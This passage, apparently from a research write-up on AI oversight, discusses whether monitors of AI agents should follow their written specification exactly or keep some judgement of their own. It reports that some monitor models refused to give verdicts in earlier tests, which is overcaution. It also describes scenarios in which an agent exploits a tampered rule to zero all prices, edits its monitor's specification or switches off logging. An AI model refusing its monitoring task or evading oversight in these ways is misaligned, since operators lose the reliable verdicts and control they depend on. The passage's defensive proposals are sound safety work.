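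For a monitor of agents, the more immediate dangers are a careless operator and an unauthorised change to the rules. For example, somebody might edit the company's specification so that it permits any change to rates.csv. If the agent then sets every price to zero, a monitor that follows the specification exactly will approve the action, while one that also uses some judgement of its own might still flag it.

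The main argument for obedience is that it makes a monitor predictable. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, because thousands of people have to reach the same verdict on the same post. An operator can test an obedient monitor with flip pairs and know roughly what it will do. If the monitor sometimes overrules its specification, the operator also has to work out when it will do so, which depends on training the operator can't inspect.

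A monitor also has little basis for telling a bad specification from an unusual one. The rule allowing bulk deletions in /scratch, for example, looks reckless out of context. Training a monitor to resist rules that look dangerous would therefore bring back some of the over-flagging that the specification was supposed to prevent.

The altered rule about prices differs from the legitimate rule about deletions mostly in who approved it, and ordinary software can check that. The company can store the specification where the agent can't edit it and require a second person to approve each change. It can also rerun a fixed set of test actions after every change. If "sets every price to zero, with no ticket" switches from a violation to a permitted action, someone should review the edit before it takes effect.

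These checks don't help if the people who approve the rules make a mistake, so there is still a case for keeping some of the monitor's own judgement. But refusing to give a verdict, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did in earlier tests, is a bad way to use that judgement, because the operator learns neither what the rules require nor what the monitor objects to. It would be better for the monitor to apply the specification and report its concerns separately. It could review each new version of the specification once and warn that it permits unapproved price changes, so the company would have one warning to consider instead of one for every action.

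The company could also include a few rules that later edits can't remove, such as one to flag any attempt by the agent to change the monitor's specification. An advantage of a written rule over trained reluctance is that a tester can read it and check that the monitor applies it.

A harder problem is that training for obedience might weaken the prior where the operator still needs it, for actions that no rule covers, such as switching off logging. The policies in CoPE's training data were meant to give a clear answer for every text, so CoPE wasn't trained to recognise gaps, and it can't report one because it can only answer 0 or 1. DynaGuard's results on harmful content suggest that learning custom rules doesn't have to erase a model's knowledge of harm, but those tests supplied a policy that forbade the harm.

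Nobody seems to have measured this loss directly. An operator could do so by collecting actions that the specification doesn't cover and comparing the monitor's verdicts on them before and after training. If the retrained monitor passes actions that it used to flag, the operator could add examples with incomplete specifications to the training data, to teach the monitor to answer "not covered" and give its own assessment of the risk.
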